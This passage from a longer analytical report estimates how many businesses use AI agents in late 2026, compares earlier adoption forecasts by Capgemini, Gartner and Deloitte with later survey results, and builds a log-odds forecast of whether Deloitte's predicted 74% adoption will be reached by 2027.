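Growth since then is real enough, because the wording stayed the same for almost a year. The Census results rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, as tabulated in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the data consultancy Kent Applied. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the average over six surveys had reached 40.7% by then, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, by the software developer Willison (2026).

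On 19 October 2026 the Census Bureau changed the question again to comply with an executive order. The question now refers to "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The new name appears to have made little difference so far: the first two surveys since the change found rates of 24.2% and 25.0%. But the bureau also replaced its examples of AI, and two surveys are too few to rule out a small effect.

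### Official statistics on agents

The Census Bureau's regular question does not separate agents from other AI. It lists "virtual agents" among its examples, but a firm that uses a customer-service agent gives the same answer as one that uses software to forecast sales. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes a longer set of AI questions, which covers 15 business functions, training and changes to workflows. The main results divide AI use by function and by workers' tasks, but do not include a rate for agents.

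The OECD, a group of rich countries, also counts AI in general. It estimates that 20% of firms with at least 10 employees and 52% of those with at least 250 used AI in 2025, according to WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026). *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, has a section on which AI technologies businesses use. That section is the most promising place to look for an official count of agents.

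General figures for AI use still set an upper limit on agent use. If the Census figure is right, no more than about 41% of US firms with at least 250 employees can be using agents. KPMG's 62% doesn't necessarily contradict this, because a company with $1 billion in revenue is usually much bigger than one with 250 employees.

Firm size doesn't fully explain why the surveys disagree, though. Bonney and colleagues found that only 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used any AI around the turn of the year. KPMG reported soon afterwards that 80% of large technology companies had deployed agents. The groups are not identical, but it seems likely that KPMG's respondents are keener on AI than other large companies, that the Census survey misses some use, or both.

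Payment records don't rely on survey answers, but they have other problems. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents an index from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. In September 2026, more than half of Ramp's business customers paid for an AI product, though the post describes them as "all businesses". That share is twice the Census rate for the same month, even though the index misses free tools and AI built into other software. The index also doesn't count agents separately.

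TechRadar's *'The EU's next chapter in AI is agentic'* reports OpenAI data showing that agents produced 55% of the output tokens (the small pieces of text that a model generates) of its business customers in the European Union. This share of text doesn't show how many companies use agents, because an agent may generate a great deal of text on a single task, and a few heavy users could account for much of the total.

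### A range for late 2026

A defensible estimate is that 40% to 62% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue use agents. The low end is the share of McKinsey's respondents whose company was scaling agents in at least one function in May and June 2026. The high end is the share of US leaders in KPMG's third-quarter survey who reported deployment, which may include companies still building their systems. In Gartner's newest survey of technology executives, 37% had deployed agents, which supports the lower half of the range.

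The 40% figure is about six months old, and if large companies kept adding 13 points a year, it would be around 46% by now. But the surveys may overstate adoption, because all three firms sell advice on technology and people who care about AI are probably more willing to answer a survey about it. There is no good way to tell which error is larger. If a single number is needed, just under 50% seems reasonable.

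Counting trials raises the range to between 73% and 88%. The low end is the share of McKinsey's large-company group that reported at least experimenting with agents, and the high end is KPMG's second-quarter total for pilots and deployments. These figures measure how many large companies have at least tried agents. They are a poor baseline for Deloitte's 74% because that figure excludes minimal use.

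Rates for broader groups of firms are much lower, and we have to estimate them indirectly. About 89% of McKinsey's respondents worked at organisations that used AI regularly. If that share was the same for companies of every size, about 45% of the large companies using AI were scaling agents, as were about 25% of the smaller ones. Applying those proportions to the Census Bureau's figure of 41% for US firms with at least 250 employees suggests that 10% to 18% of those firms were scaling agents.

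Most firms are tiny, so a survey of small businesses is a better guide to firms of all sizes. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of graduates of the bank's training programme for small-business owners. Of those who used AI, 18% used agents. If the same were true of the 25% of US firms that use AI, between 4% and 5% of all US firms would be using agents. This estimate is rough because owners who sign up for such a programme are not typical.

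| Which organisations | What counts as use | Share, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion in revenue | Scaling or deployed in at least one part of the business | 40% to 62% |
| Over $1 billion in revenue | Any use, including trials | 73% to 88% |
| US firms with at least 250 employees | Scaling in at least one function | 10% to 18% (rough estimate) |
| All US firms with employees | Any use | 4% to 5% (rough estimate) |

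A forecast about "large organisations" could refer to either the first or the third row, and the starting figures differ by a factor of about three or four. The first row is the closer match for Deloitte's 74%, because all of Deloitte's respondents worked at organisations that already used AI daily. The match is not exact, since a company can be scaling agents in one department while its leaders consider its use of agents minimal.

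## How earlier forecasts compare with what happened

Since September 2023 the US Census Bureau has asked businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to use it within six months. The best check of those expectations is *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper by Highfill and Samuels that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis released in July 2026. It compares the share of firms in each industry that expected to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later. Because the comparison is by industry rather than by firm, a firm that wrongly expected to start could cancel out one that started without expecting to.

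*Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the bureau's summary, reports that expected and actual use were within 2 percentage points on average. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and by late 2025 their expectations were close to actual use. Highfill and Samuels call this a learning curve, though the bureau cautions that only a longer data series could confirm it.

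The accuracy of forecasts varied greatly between industries. According to the trade publication TechInformed, firms in finance and professional services were still underestimating their growth at the end of 2025. Some of the variation is probably noise. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group think tank, puts the standard error of the Census figures for single industries at 1 to 3 points, which is as large as the average forecasting error.

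### Why 2 points was a large error

Published Census figures allow three national comparisons.

| When firms answered | Using AI then | Expected within six months | Actual, about six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | about 5.7% |
| November 2025 | 17.3% | about 21% | just over 21% |

The early figures come from *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024). Allen reports that use grew by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies the starting level of 5.7% (3.9 / 0.68). The last row uses the Census Bureau's broader question, so its levels are not comparable with the others.

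In the first row, firms expected a rise of 2.6 points and got 1.7, about two-thirds of what they expected. In the second, they got about a quarter. TechInformed's account of the paper gives lower growth rates for late 2023, when firms expected more than 25% and achieved 14%. The two sets of figures don't match, but both show a clear shortfall.

When about 5% of firms used AI, an error of 2 percentage points was 40% of the figure the firms were forecasting. It was also about as large as the change they were forecasting, since AI use rose by only about 2 points every six months even in the faster year to September 2025. A forecast of no change would have missed by 1.7 points in the first row and by 0.3 in the second, where it would have been closer than the firms' own forecast, which missed by 0.9.

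Firms' expectations look much more accurate after that. Goldschlag found that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still following its earlier trend, and that growth in actual use sped up about six months later. Extrapolating that trend would have missed the acceleration. In November 2025, a forecast of no change would have missed by about 4 percentage points, while the firms missed by less than one. Whether they guessed slightly too low or slightly too high depends on which weeks we average. Bonney and colleagues, using answers from November to January, put expected use at 22%, slightly above the outcome.

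### From six months to two years

This record is mildly encouraging about what businesses know, but it is little help in judging two-year forecasts of agents. Much of what a firm will do over the next six months is already settled. In the 2024 paper, Bonney and colleagues found that 52% of the firms expecting to use AI were already using it, so about half were only expecting to continue. Two years leave far more time for budgets, priorities and the technology itself to change. Connecting an agent to a company's systems is also a bigger step than paying for a chatbot, which is enough for a firm to count as an AI user.

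In the same paper, 23% of firms did not know whether they would be using AI in six months. The Census Bureau counts these firms in the total. Leaving them out would have raised the forecast for autumn 2024 from 6.6% to 8.6%, well above the actual rate. The five answers that Deloitte published for its two-year question add up to 100% without any "don't know", though it is hard to believe that all 3,235 leaders had a clear view of 2027.

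If the learning curve is real, how far to trust a forecast depends partly on how far along the curve the technology is. In 2025, agents were about as new to most companies as generative AI had been in 2023, when firms expected too much. But firms can also underestimate growth once a technology improves quickly, as they did in the middle phase, and agents have improved quickly since 2025.

### Forecasts of job cuts

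Business leaders have done worse at forecasting what AI will do to their workforce. Tinkoff and colleagues report that in McKinsey's mid-2025 survey, 32% of respondents whose organisations used AI expected it to reduce their total headcount over the next year. When McKinsey repeated the survey about ten months later, 14% reported that it had. The 552 people who answered in both years showed the same pattern, so a change in the sample does not explain the gap.

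Respondents also overestimated headcount growth. In 2025, 13% expected AI to increase headcount, and a year later 8% reported an increase. Two-thirds reported little or no change, compared with the 43% who had expected that. So respondents expected AI to change headcount more than it did, in both directions. They have not become more cautious since, as 39% now expect cuts over the coming year.

In Deloitte's survey, 36% of companies expected to fully automate at least 10% of their jobs within a year, a period that ended in late summer 2026. That is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's survey, in which only 14% reported any AI-related decline in staff numbers, though a company can automate a job and give the person another one. IT application leaders were more cautious in Gartner's 2025 survey, where only 7% strongly agreed that agents would replace workers within two to four years.

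Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons that early users gave for adopting AI between 2016 and 2018 with later economic data for each industry. They found no statistically significant relative fall in labour's contribution to output growth in industries where firms had wanted to automate work. Their industry-level data could not show whether individual firms had achieved their aims.

This evidence suggests that leaders expect adoption to have effects sooner than it does. But we can't use it to work out how much to lower adoption forecasts, because headcount depends on sales, hiring plans and much else besides AI, which makes it harder to predict than whether a company will use agents.

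### Capgemini's 82%

Most of the period covered by the oldest large survey forecast about agents has now passed. In May and June 2024, the consulting firm Capgemini surveyed 1,100 executives at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. The sample covered 14 countries, and 96% of the organisations had started to explore generative AI, according to Capgemini's *Organizations report a four-fold increase in the deployment of generative AI*. NBC San Diego reported the headline finding that 82% planned to integrate agents within one to three years.

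The breakdown in Capgemini Research Institute's *Harnessing the value of generative AI* (2024) is more useful:

- 10% already used agents.
- 52% planned to use them within the next year.
- 30% planned to use them in two to three years.
- 7% had no plans to explore them.

The 82% excludes companies that already had agents. If every company had followed its plan, 62% of the companies surveyed would have been using agents by mid-2025, and 92% would be using them by mid-2027.

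To score the forecast, we need later figures for companies of about the same size. In an April 2025 survey of 1,500 executives, Capgemini Research Institute (2025) found that 14% had implemented agents, nearly all of them at partial scale, and another 23% had launched pilots. Capgemini thought this adoption was so fast that it went back to 900 of the respondents to confirm their answers. McKinsey's figures for companies above $1 billion provide a second measure.

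| Measure | Forecast if every plan held | Implemented or scaling | Including pilots and trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capgemini Research Institute, April 2025 | 62% by mid-2025 | 14% | 37% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, mid-2025 | 62% | 27% | 70% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, mid-2026 | between 62% and 92% | 40% | 73% |

The one-year forecast was much too high for regular use. Executives expected a rise of 52 percentage points, but the actual rise was 4 points by Capgemini's own count or 17 by McKinsey's. For trials, the forecast was too high on one measure and too low on the other. The forecast's accuracy therefore depends on whether executives who planned to be "using" agents within a year meant a pilot.

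Capgemini's definition suggests a stricter standard, because it required agents to do complex work "with minimal or limited direct human oversight". Very few companies had agents like that in 2025. But executives don't necessarily keep the definition in mind when they fill in a survey, and many who answered "within the next year" may have meant only that they would have started by then.

Adoption looks likely to fall short of the three-year part of the forecast, though that period has not ended. In mid-2026, 27% of large companies in McKinsey's survey were not even trialling agents, whereas only 7% of the executives Capgemini surveyed had reported no plans to use them. For the forecast to come true, most of the remaining companies would have to start by next summer.

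That deadline can become less clear when a figure is repeated, as with Deloitte's 74%. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action*, written with Capgemini, also reports that 82% of executives plan to adopt agents "within the next one to three years".

### Two more survey forecasts

In Gartner's mid-2025 survey of technology executives, 17% had AI agents and 64% planned to deploy them within 24 months. If those plans had been spread evenly over the two years, the share with agents would have reached 49% by mid-2026. It reached 37%, a rise of 20 points instead of 32, or a bit under two-thirds of the expected increase. The two years' samples differ, and executives may have scheduled more of their deployments for the second year, so the real shortfall could be smaller.

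Deloitte's 2025 survey also contains a forecast with a much closer deadline. Leaders at 25% of organisations said they had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into production, and 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months, which means by March 2026 at the latest.

Checking this forecast properly would require asking the same question again. The closest substitute is McKinsey's survey, in which the share of AI-using organisations that were scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% in 2025 to 44% in 2026. McKinsey's question differs from Deloitte's, but a rise of 29 points in six months would be much faster than that. Deloitte's own report also gives a reason for doubt, warning that projects expected to take three months can take 18 once a company has to connect them to its existing systems.

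A company could also do everything it had planned and still miss the target, because the target is a share of its experiments, and starting new ones lowers that share. Suppose a company has ten experiments, three of them in production. Moving two more into production brings it to 50%. But if it has also started ten new experiments, it has five out of twenty in production, or 25%.

### What the analysts predicted

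Analyst forecasts are a research firm's own judgement, so they don't necessarily share survey respondents' optimism. In November 2024, Deloitte's analysts predicted that 25% of companies using generative AI would launch agent pilots or proofs of concept in 2025, and that 50% would have done so by 2027. The forecast was too low. By April 2025, Capgemini had already found 37% piloting agents or going further. By that summer, more than half of McKinsey's respondents, at large and small companies alike, worked at companies that were at least experimenting with agents.

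It is a little surprising that a consulting firm underestimated interest in agents, but one forecast can't show that analysts are generally more cautious than executives. Deloitte's error is compatible with Capgemini's. Pilots are cheap and a small team can start one in weeks, so they spread faster than the analysts expected, while regular use took longer than the executives planned.

Gartner predicted in August 2025 that 40% of business software applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. The deadline is less than four weeks away, and there is no good public measure to check the prediction against. The adoption surveys count companies rather than software products. Checking the prediction would require a list of business applications and a rule for deciding which of their features are agents.

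Even a correct forecast of how many products will include agents would be weak evidence of how much businesses use them. A software company can add an agent to a product that thousands of businesses already own, and most of those businesses may never switch it on. The number of products with agents could therefore rise eightfold with little change in how much work agents do.

Some predictions are too vague to score. Capgemini's innovation chief, Brier, suggested in 2024 that applications with several agents working together were what "we should expect next year", NBC San Diego reported. Such applications did appear, but in KPMG's survey for early 2026 only 9% of large US companies were orchestrating several agents. Brier gave no number, so the prediction could be judged either right or wrong.

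### When plans predict behaviour

Researchers have studied the gap between plans and behaviour since the 1940s, mostly by asking households whether they intended to buy a car or an appliance. In 1966 the economist Thomas Juster explained that people answer "yes" only when a purchase is fairly likely, so "no" covers everything from no chance to a moderate one. Far more households answered "no" than "yes", and they made most of the purchases. Juster instead asked people to rate their chance of buying from 0 to 10, and those answers predicted car purchases better.

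Manski (1990), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, worked out how much a yes-or-no question can reveal even in the best case. Suppose respondents judge their own chances correctly and answer "yes" whenever the chance is above 50%. Then at least half of those who answer "yes" will act, and at most half of those who answer "no". If *p* is the share answering "yes", the share who eventually act, *q*, must lie in this range:

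*p*/2 ≤ *q* ≤ (1 + *p*)/2

If 60% answer "yes", the actual figure can be anywhere from 30% to 80%. The range is 50 points wide whatever share answers "yes", and surveying more people does not narrow it.

| | 60 firms answering "yes" | 40 firms answering "no" | Firms expected to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First industry | 55% chance each | 5% chance each | 35 |
| Second industry | 95% chance each | 45% chance each | 75 |

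The headline for both industries would be "60% plan to use agents". If respondents instead gave the probability that they would use agents, the average would be 35% in one industry and 75% in the other.

We can use Manski's range to check the Capgemini executives' forecasts. At least half of the 52% planning to start using agents within a year should have done so, and at most half of the other 37%. If the 10% already using agents continued, between 36% and about 81% should have been using them by mid-2025. The measured figures for regular use, 14% and 27%, are both below that range. The executives may have been more optimistic than well-informed people would have been, or they may have been counting pilots. Manski's range also fails when something unforeseen affects every firm at once, and agents may have been harder to put to work in 2024 and 2025 than almost anyone expected.

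Later research supports asking for probabilities. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002) concluded in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting* that probabilities reveal more than yes-or-no answers, and that forecasters need a scale to convert stated intentions into true ones. Manski (2004) made the wider case for collecting probabilities in economic surveys. Even good questions have limits. Sun and Morwitz (2010) point out in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior* that plans change after the interview and that answers often contain systematic biases.

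The industry surveys of agents don't seem to record how confident respondents are in their forecasts. Deloitte's five-point scale, for example, records how much use leaders expect but not how sure they are. A leader who is certain of moderate use and one who thinks it slightly more likely than not would tick the same box.

In *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (1997), Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta set out to identify when plans are more reliable, and they published the full results in 2007. Plans predicted purchases better for existing products than for new ones, for durable goods than for things people use up, and over short periods than over long ones. They were also more reliable when people answered about a specific brand or model instead of a whole category, and they predicted how many people would try a product better than they predicted its total sales.

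Two-year forecasts of agent adoption fall short on most of these conditions. In 2024 and 2025 agents were new, the forecast period was long, and the surveys asked about agents in general rather than a particular system for a particular job. The last condition, that surveys predict how many buyers will try a product better than they predict total sales, fits the record closely. Capgemini's 62% was plausible as the share of companies trying agents but far too high as the share using them regularly. A forecast of how much work agents will do is more like a forecast of total sales, so it deserves less trust than a forecast of how many companies will have tried them.

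Stated plans can still help forecasters. For existing products, Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, found that forecasts based on purchase intentions could beat a simple extrapolation of past sales, although an earlier study had found otherwise. Averaging the forecasts from the different methods did better still, with errors about a third lower than extrapolation alone. In 2024 there was almost no past use of agents to extrapolate from. There are now at least two years of survey figures, so forecasters can combine companies' plans with their actual rate of adoption.

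## Correcting a two-year forecast, with a worked example

The leaders Deloitte surveyed expected the share of companies making at least moderate use of agents to rise from 23% to 74% by autumn 2027. Most earlier forecasts of this kind were too high, so the actual share will probably be below 74%, but planners need a more specific estimate. A forecaster can do better by starting from how fast adoption has been growing, considering what could change that pace, and then giving a range and a probability.

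### What would count as true

The forecast is correct if, in August and September 2027, Deloitte asks leaders at organisations that already use AI every day the same question again, and at least 74% answer "moderate", "extensive" or "fully integrated".

Deloitte may not ask this question again. Its survey series has run for seven years, but the questions change. Deloitte (2026) reports that in the previous edition, 26% of respondents said their organisations were exploring the development of autonomous agents to a large or very large extent. That figure can't be compared with the 23% using agents at least moderately. We therefore also need a substitute test, which we should choose before the results are in.

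### The log-odds scale

New technology usually spreads along an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first, fastest when about half of companies have adopted the technology, and slow again when only the reluctant remain. Percentage points are therefore a poor measure of progress along the curve. The adoption figure in KPMG's survey rose by 43 points between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Adding two years of growth at that rate to Deloitte's 23% would give an impossible 109%.

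Log-odds avoid this problem. If *p* is the share of companies using agents, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

*x* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

| Share | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 23% | 0.30 | −1.21 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 74% | 2.85 | 1.05 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 2.20 |

Suppose new adoption each year is proportional both to the share of companies already using agents, whose example others copy, and to the share still without them. The share using agents then follows an S-curve, and its log-odds rise by the same amount every year. A rise from 10% to 23% is as large in log-odds as a rise from 50% to 73%. Log-odds of *x* correspond to a share of *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*x*).

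Deloitte's forecast needs a rise from −1.21 to 1.05. That is 2.25 over two years, or 1.13 a year.

The log-odds scale seems to suit this kind of data. In Deloitte's table, the rises that leaders expected at the three cut-offs range from 20 to 51 percentage points. In log-odds, they are much closer together: 1.85 for any use, 2.25 for at least moderate use and 2.53 for extensive use or more. So a pace measured at one cut-off can serve as a rough guide to the pace at another, though these figures are only expectations.

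If Deloitte drops the question, other surveys can be used to test the forecast. If Deloitte's leaders are right, the figures in those surveys should rise by about 2.25 on the log-odds scale from their 2025 levels. That would take McKinsey's large companies from 27% to 78%, Gartner's technology executives from 17% to 66% and KPMG's large US companies from 42% to 87%. In that case, the forecast counts as true if at least two of these three surveys reach those levels by autumn 2027.

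### Which survey to follow

In McKinsey's survey, the share of large companies scaling agents rose from 27% to 40%, or 0.59 in log-odds. Two rises of that size would take Deloitte's 23% to 49%. But Tinkoff and colleagues collected the two rounds of McKinsey answers only about ten months apart, from 25 June to 29 July 2025 and from 4 May to 8 June 2026. The yearly rise is therefore 0.69, and two years at that pace would take Deloitte's 23% to 54%.

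To estimate the share for companies of all sizes, we combine the two groups, weighting them by their number of respondents in 2026 (595 at large companies and 1,035 at smaller ones). This gives 23.2% in 2025 and 28.6% in 2026, a rise of 0.28 in log-odds. Two such rises would take 23% to 34%, or to 37% after the same correction for time.

The table applies the method to each available survey.

| Survey | Start | End | Rise per year | Where 23% would be after two years |
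|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues, all companies | 23.2% | 28.6% | 0.33 | 37% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, over $1 billion | 27% | 40% | 0.69 | 54% |
| KPMG, Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 42% | 62% | 0.81 | 60% |
| KPMG, Q2 2025 to Q2 2026 | 33% | 53% | 0.83 | 61% |
| Gartner's technology executives, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 17% | 37% | 1.05 | 71% |
| KPMG, Q1 2025 to Q1 2026 | 11% | 54% | 2.25 | 96% |

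Correcting for the ten-month gap changed the McKinsey result by 5 points. Choosing a different survey can change the result by almost 60 points, so most of the effort should go into choosing the survey.

KPMG's series alone gives a two-year forecast of either 60% or 96%, depending on the starting quarter. CIO Dive reported that the share with deployed agents stood at 11% for two quarters and then tripled in the next. Anyone who starts just before that jump will project it forward as if it happened every year. Fitting a straight line to the log-odds of all seven quarters gives 83%, but leaving out the first quarter lowers this to 68%, so the result still depends on where the series starts. The year-on-year comparisons that start after the jump agree with each other and with the other surveys, so they are the ones to use.

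### What goes wrong when measures are mixed

Updating Deloitte's 23% with a newer number from a different survey mixes growth with the difference between the surveys. From Deloitte's 23% to KPMG's 62% in the third quarter of 2026 is an apparent rise of 1.70 in log-odds in one year, and a second year like it would bring the share to 90%. But KPMG's figure was already 42% at about the time Deloitte measured 23%, so slightly more than half of the apparent rise is the difference between the two surveys.

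Mixing surveys can also make growth disappear. News Anyway reported 15% in full production from Deloitte's US survey in the spring of 2026, and next to that figure the 23% seems to have fallen. If we add the companies that were expanding their use, the 23% seems to have risen to 58%. Neither comparison is valid, because the US survey left out companies without agents.

The table above reduces this problem by taking only the pace of growth from each survey and keeping Deloitte's own starting point. It still assumes that "at least moderate use" among Deloitte's respondents grows about as fast as deployment does elsewhere. That seems reasonable, but no one can check it until Deloitte repeats its question.

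### Longer tasks within reach

Agents have become far more capable since leaders answered Deloitte's survey. The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

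*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports time horizon estimates of about 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February. The second estimate is very rough, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In November METR published a new assessment that used longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress is still exponential on some tasks, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

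On METR's chart, horizons have recently doubled about every four months. At that pace, a 3-hour horizon would double six times over the two years of Deloitte's forecast, reaching 192 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single general score, has also risen steadily. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

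Naam argues that such charts greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to calculate that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from Epoch's index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using generally skilled programmers, while a specialist might finish as much as ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which probably reflects how much messier real work is.

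Even if Naam's low figures are right, agents could do plenty of work in an ordinary company, such as refunds and password resets, which take a person a few minutes. Companies could therefore reach "moderate use" with today's agents, so a lack of capability is unlikely to hold most of them back.

The surveys support this. The best time horizon roughly quadrupled between August 2025 and February 2026, while agent use at the smaller companies in McKinsey's survey went from 21% to 22% over the ten months between surveys. Balakrishnan, a consultant who worked on McKinsey's survey, writes in Tinkoff and colleagues' report that the limit is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change".

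Much faster progress could still overcome that limit. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. However, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Imas and Garicano in which higher spending appears to explain much of that acceleration.

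If Lifland and colleagues are right, Deloitte's 74% could prove too low by the end of 2027. But the survey date is in August or September, and some of the probability they give to "before 2028" falls in the months after it. Companies would also need time to buy and connect the new systems. More capable agents might shorten that work. As an early sign of this, 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided against buying a software product because coding agents could help them build it themselves. That possibility is the best reason to give a figure above 74% a meaningful probability.

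### Agents in software companies already own

Adoption may also rise without companies deciding to adopt, because a supplier can add an agent to their email or accounting software and switch it on by default. In KPMG's survey for the end of 2025, 72% of leaders planned to deploy agents from trusted technology providers, so suppliers' choices strongly affect adoption.

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 33% of business software applications would include agentic AI by 2028. Two months later, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026. Either the analysts brought their forecast forward by more than a year or "task-specific agents" covers more than "agentic AI". Both forecasts predict growth, but they are too imprecise to support a numerical estimate.

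Agents that arrive this way should mainly affect the bottom of Deloitte's scale. They move a company from "not at all" to "minimal", a step 75% of Deloitte's respondents had already taken. A company reaches "moderate" only if its staff use the agents. But some leaders may tick a higher box just because agents now appear in every program they open, which would raise the survey figure without much change in the work.

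### Cost, cancelled projects and security

Agents that run all day can be expensive. In McKinsey's survey, about 20% of respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and about 10% said the same of agents. Companies with the best financial results from AI reported cost limits on coding agents about three times as often as others. Cost therefore seems to restrain heavy users most, which should hold down "extensive" use more than "moderate" use. Even so, 60% of companies expected to invest more in AI over the next year. But many are only now learning what they pay. In KPMG's survey for the second quarter of 2026, only 26% could see the full cost of running AI in real time.

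Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, which seems to contradict Deloitte's forecast. Gartner cited rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. It also accused many suppliers of "agent washing", or relabelling chatbots and older automation as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of suppliers were genuine.

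Both forecasts can come true, because one counts projects and the other counts companies. If a company has three projects, each with a 40% chance of cancellation, and they fail independently, the chance that it loses all three is 0.4³, or about 6%. The real risk is higher because a budget cut or a security scare could end all of them at once, but most companies that start several projects will still keep at least one.

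The announcement also gives little evidence for the prediction. Its only survey results come from a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, in which 19% reported significant investment in agents and 42% reported conservative investment. The poll didn't ask about cancellations. Gartner's analyst blamed the expected cancellations on the immaturity of the models available in mid-2025, which has since become a weaker reason to cancel a project. The forecast is a good warning against counting pilots as lasting adoption, but it gives no reason to expect overall use to fall.

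Security is harder to judge because its effect could be sudden. During 2025, the share of KPMG's respondents who named cybersecurity as the greatest barrier to their AI goals rose from 68% to 80%, while deployment more than doubled. By the third quarter of 2026, 73% were confident that they could manage AI risks at scale, up from 57% one quarter earlier. Worry about security has evidently not stopped the rollout so far, but a widely reported attack through agents might stop it, at least for the few months that matter here.

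### A range and a probability

The trend already includes most of these pressures. Throughout the year the surveys measured, models were improving quickly, suppliers were adding agents to their products, and companies were worrying about cost and security. Adjusting the forecast for these pressures would count them twice, unless they are about to become stronger or weaker. Faster AI progress would raise the forecast, while a major security failure would lower it.

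A reasonable central pace is 0.85, the average of the three large-company surveys (0.69, 0.81 and 1.05), using KPMG's latest year-on-year figure. At that pace, 23% becomes 62% in two years.

Companies' plans suggest a slightly higher figure. In Gartner's newest survey of technology executives, 37% had deployed agents and 34% planned to within a year. In the previous year, the actual rise was a little under two-thirds of what the plans implied. If that ratio holds, Gartner's figure will reach about 58% in the summer of 2027, which corresponds to 67% on Deloitte's measure.

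The uncertainty comes mainly from the pace and the survey itself. The McKinsey figure for all companies and the three large-company figures have a standard deviation of about 0.3 a year, or 0.6 over two years. The survey adds uncertainty because Deloitte may reach different people next time and leaders may change their idea of "moderate". The allowance of 0.35 for this, about 8 percentage points near the centre, is a judgement. The combined standard deviation is √(0.6² + 0.35²) = 0.7.

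If the errors follow a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, there is an 80% chance that the result will lie between 40% and 80%, and a 21% chance that it will be at least 74%.

At the same pace, the figure would be around 46% now. To reach 74% in the remaining nine months, the log-odds would have to rise by 1.6 a year, nearly twice as fast as they have so far. That is possible if ordinary companies quickly put AI advances to use, but the surveys don't yet show this happening.

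This estimate assumes that Deloitte's respondents resemble those at the large companies in the other surveys. If many come from smaller firms, the right pace could be closer to 0.33, and 74% would be very unlikely. The method also assumes that adoption is heading towards 100%. If a fifth of companies never get beyond minimal use, growth will slow well before 74%. However, someone who gives the AI Futures Project's forecast a lot of weight could defend a higher probability of 35% or 40%.

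### What should change the forecast

The next edition of Deloitte's survey would be the best evidence, provided it repeats the question. If it follows the same schedule as the last one, it will appear in January, with data from exactly halfway through the forecast period. The table shows how much that result should change the probability. I estimate the second year's pace as the average of the first year's pace and 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.46 for the remaining error.

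| Share with at least moderate use, autumn 2026 | Rise in the first year | Chance of at least 74% in autumn 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.59 | 2% |
| 41% | 0.84 | 11% |
| 48% | 1.13 | 38% |
| 55% | 1.41 | 73% |

A reading of 41% would match the central estimate but still cut the probability from one in five to roughly one in ten. Much of today's probability comes from the possibility that adoption has already sped up without the other surveys showing it, and a reading of 41% would make that less likely.

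KPMG's quarterly results will arrive sooner and more often, but a single quarter's result should change the forecast little. KPMG's figure for the first quarter of 2027 would be 73% at the central pace and 78% at the pace required to meet Deloitte's forecast. With about 200 respondents, the standard error is 3 points, which is too large to distinguish the two paces reliably from one survey. McKinsey's next survey has a larger sample and will be more useful if it again takes place in May and June, though the forecast will then have only about three months left.

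## How much agents do without human approval

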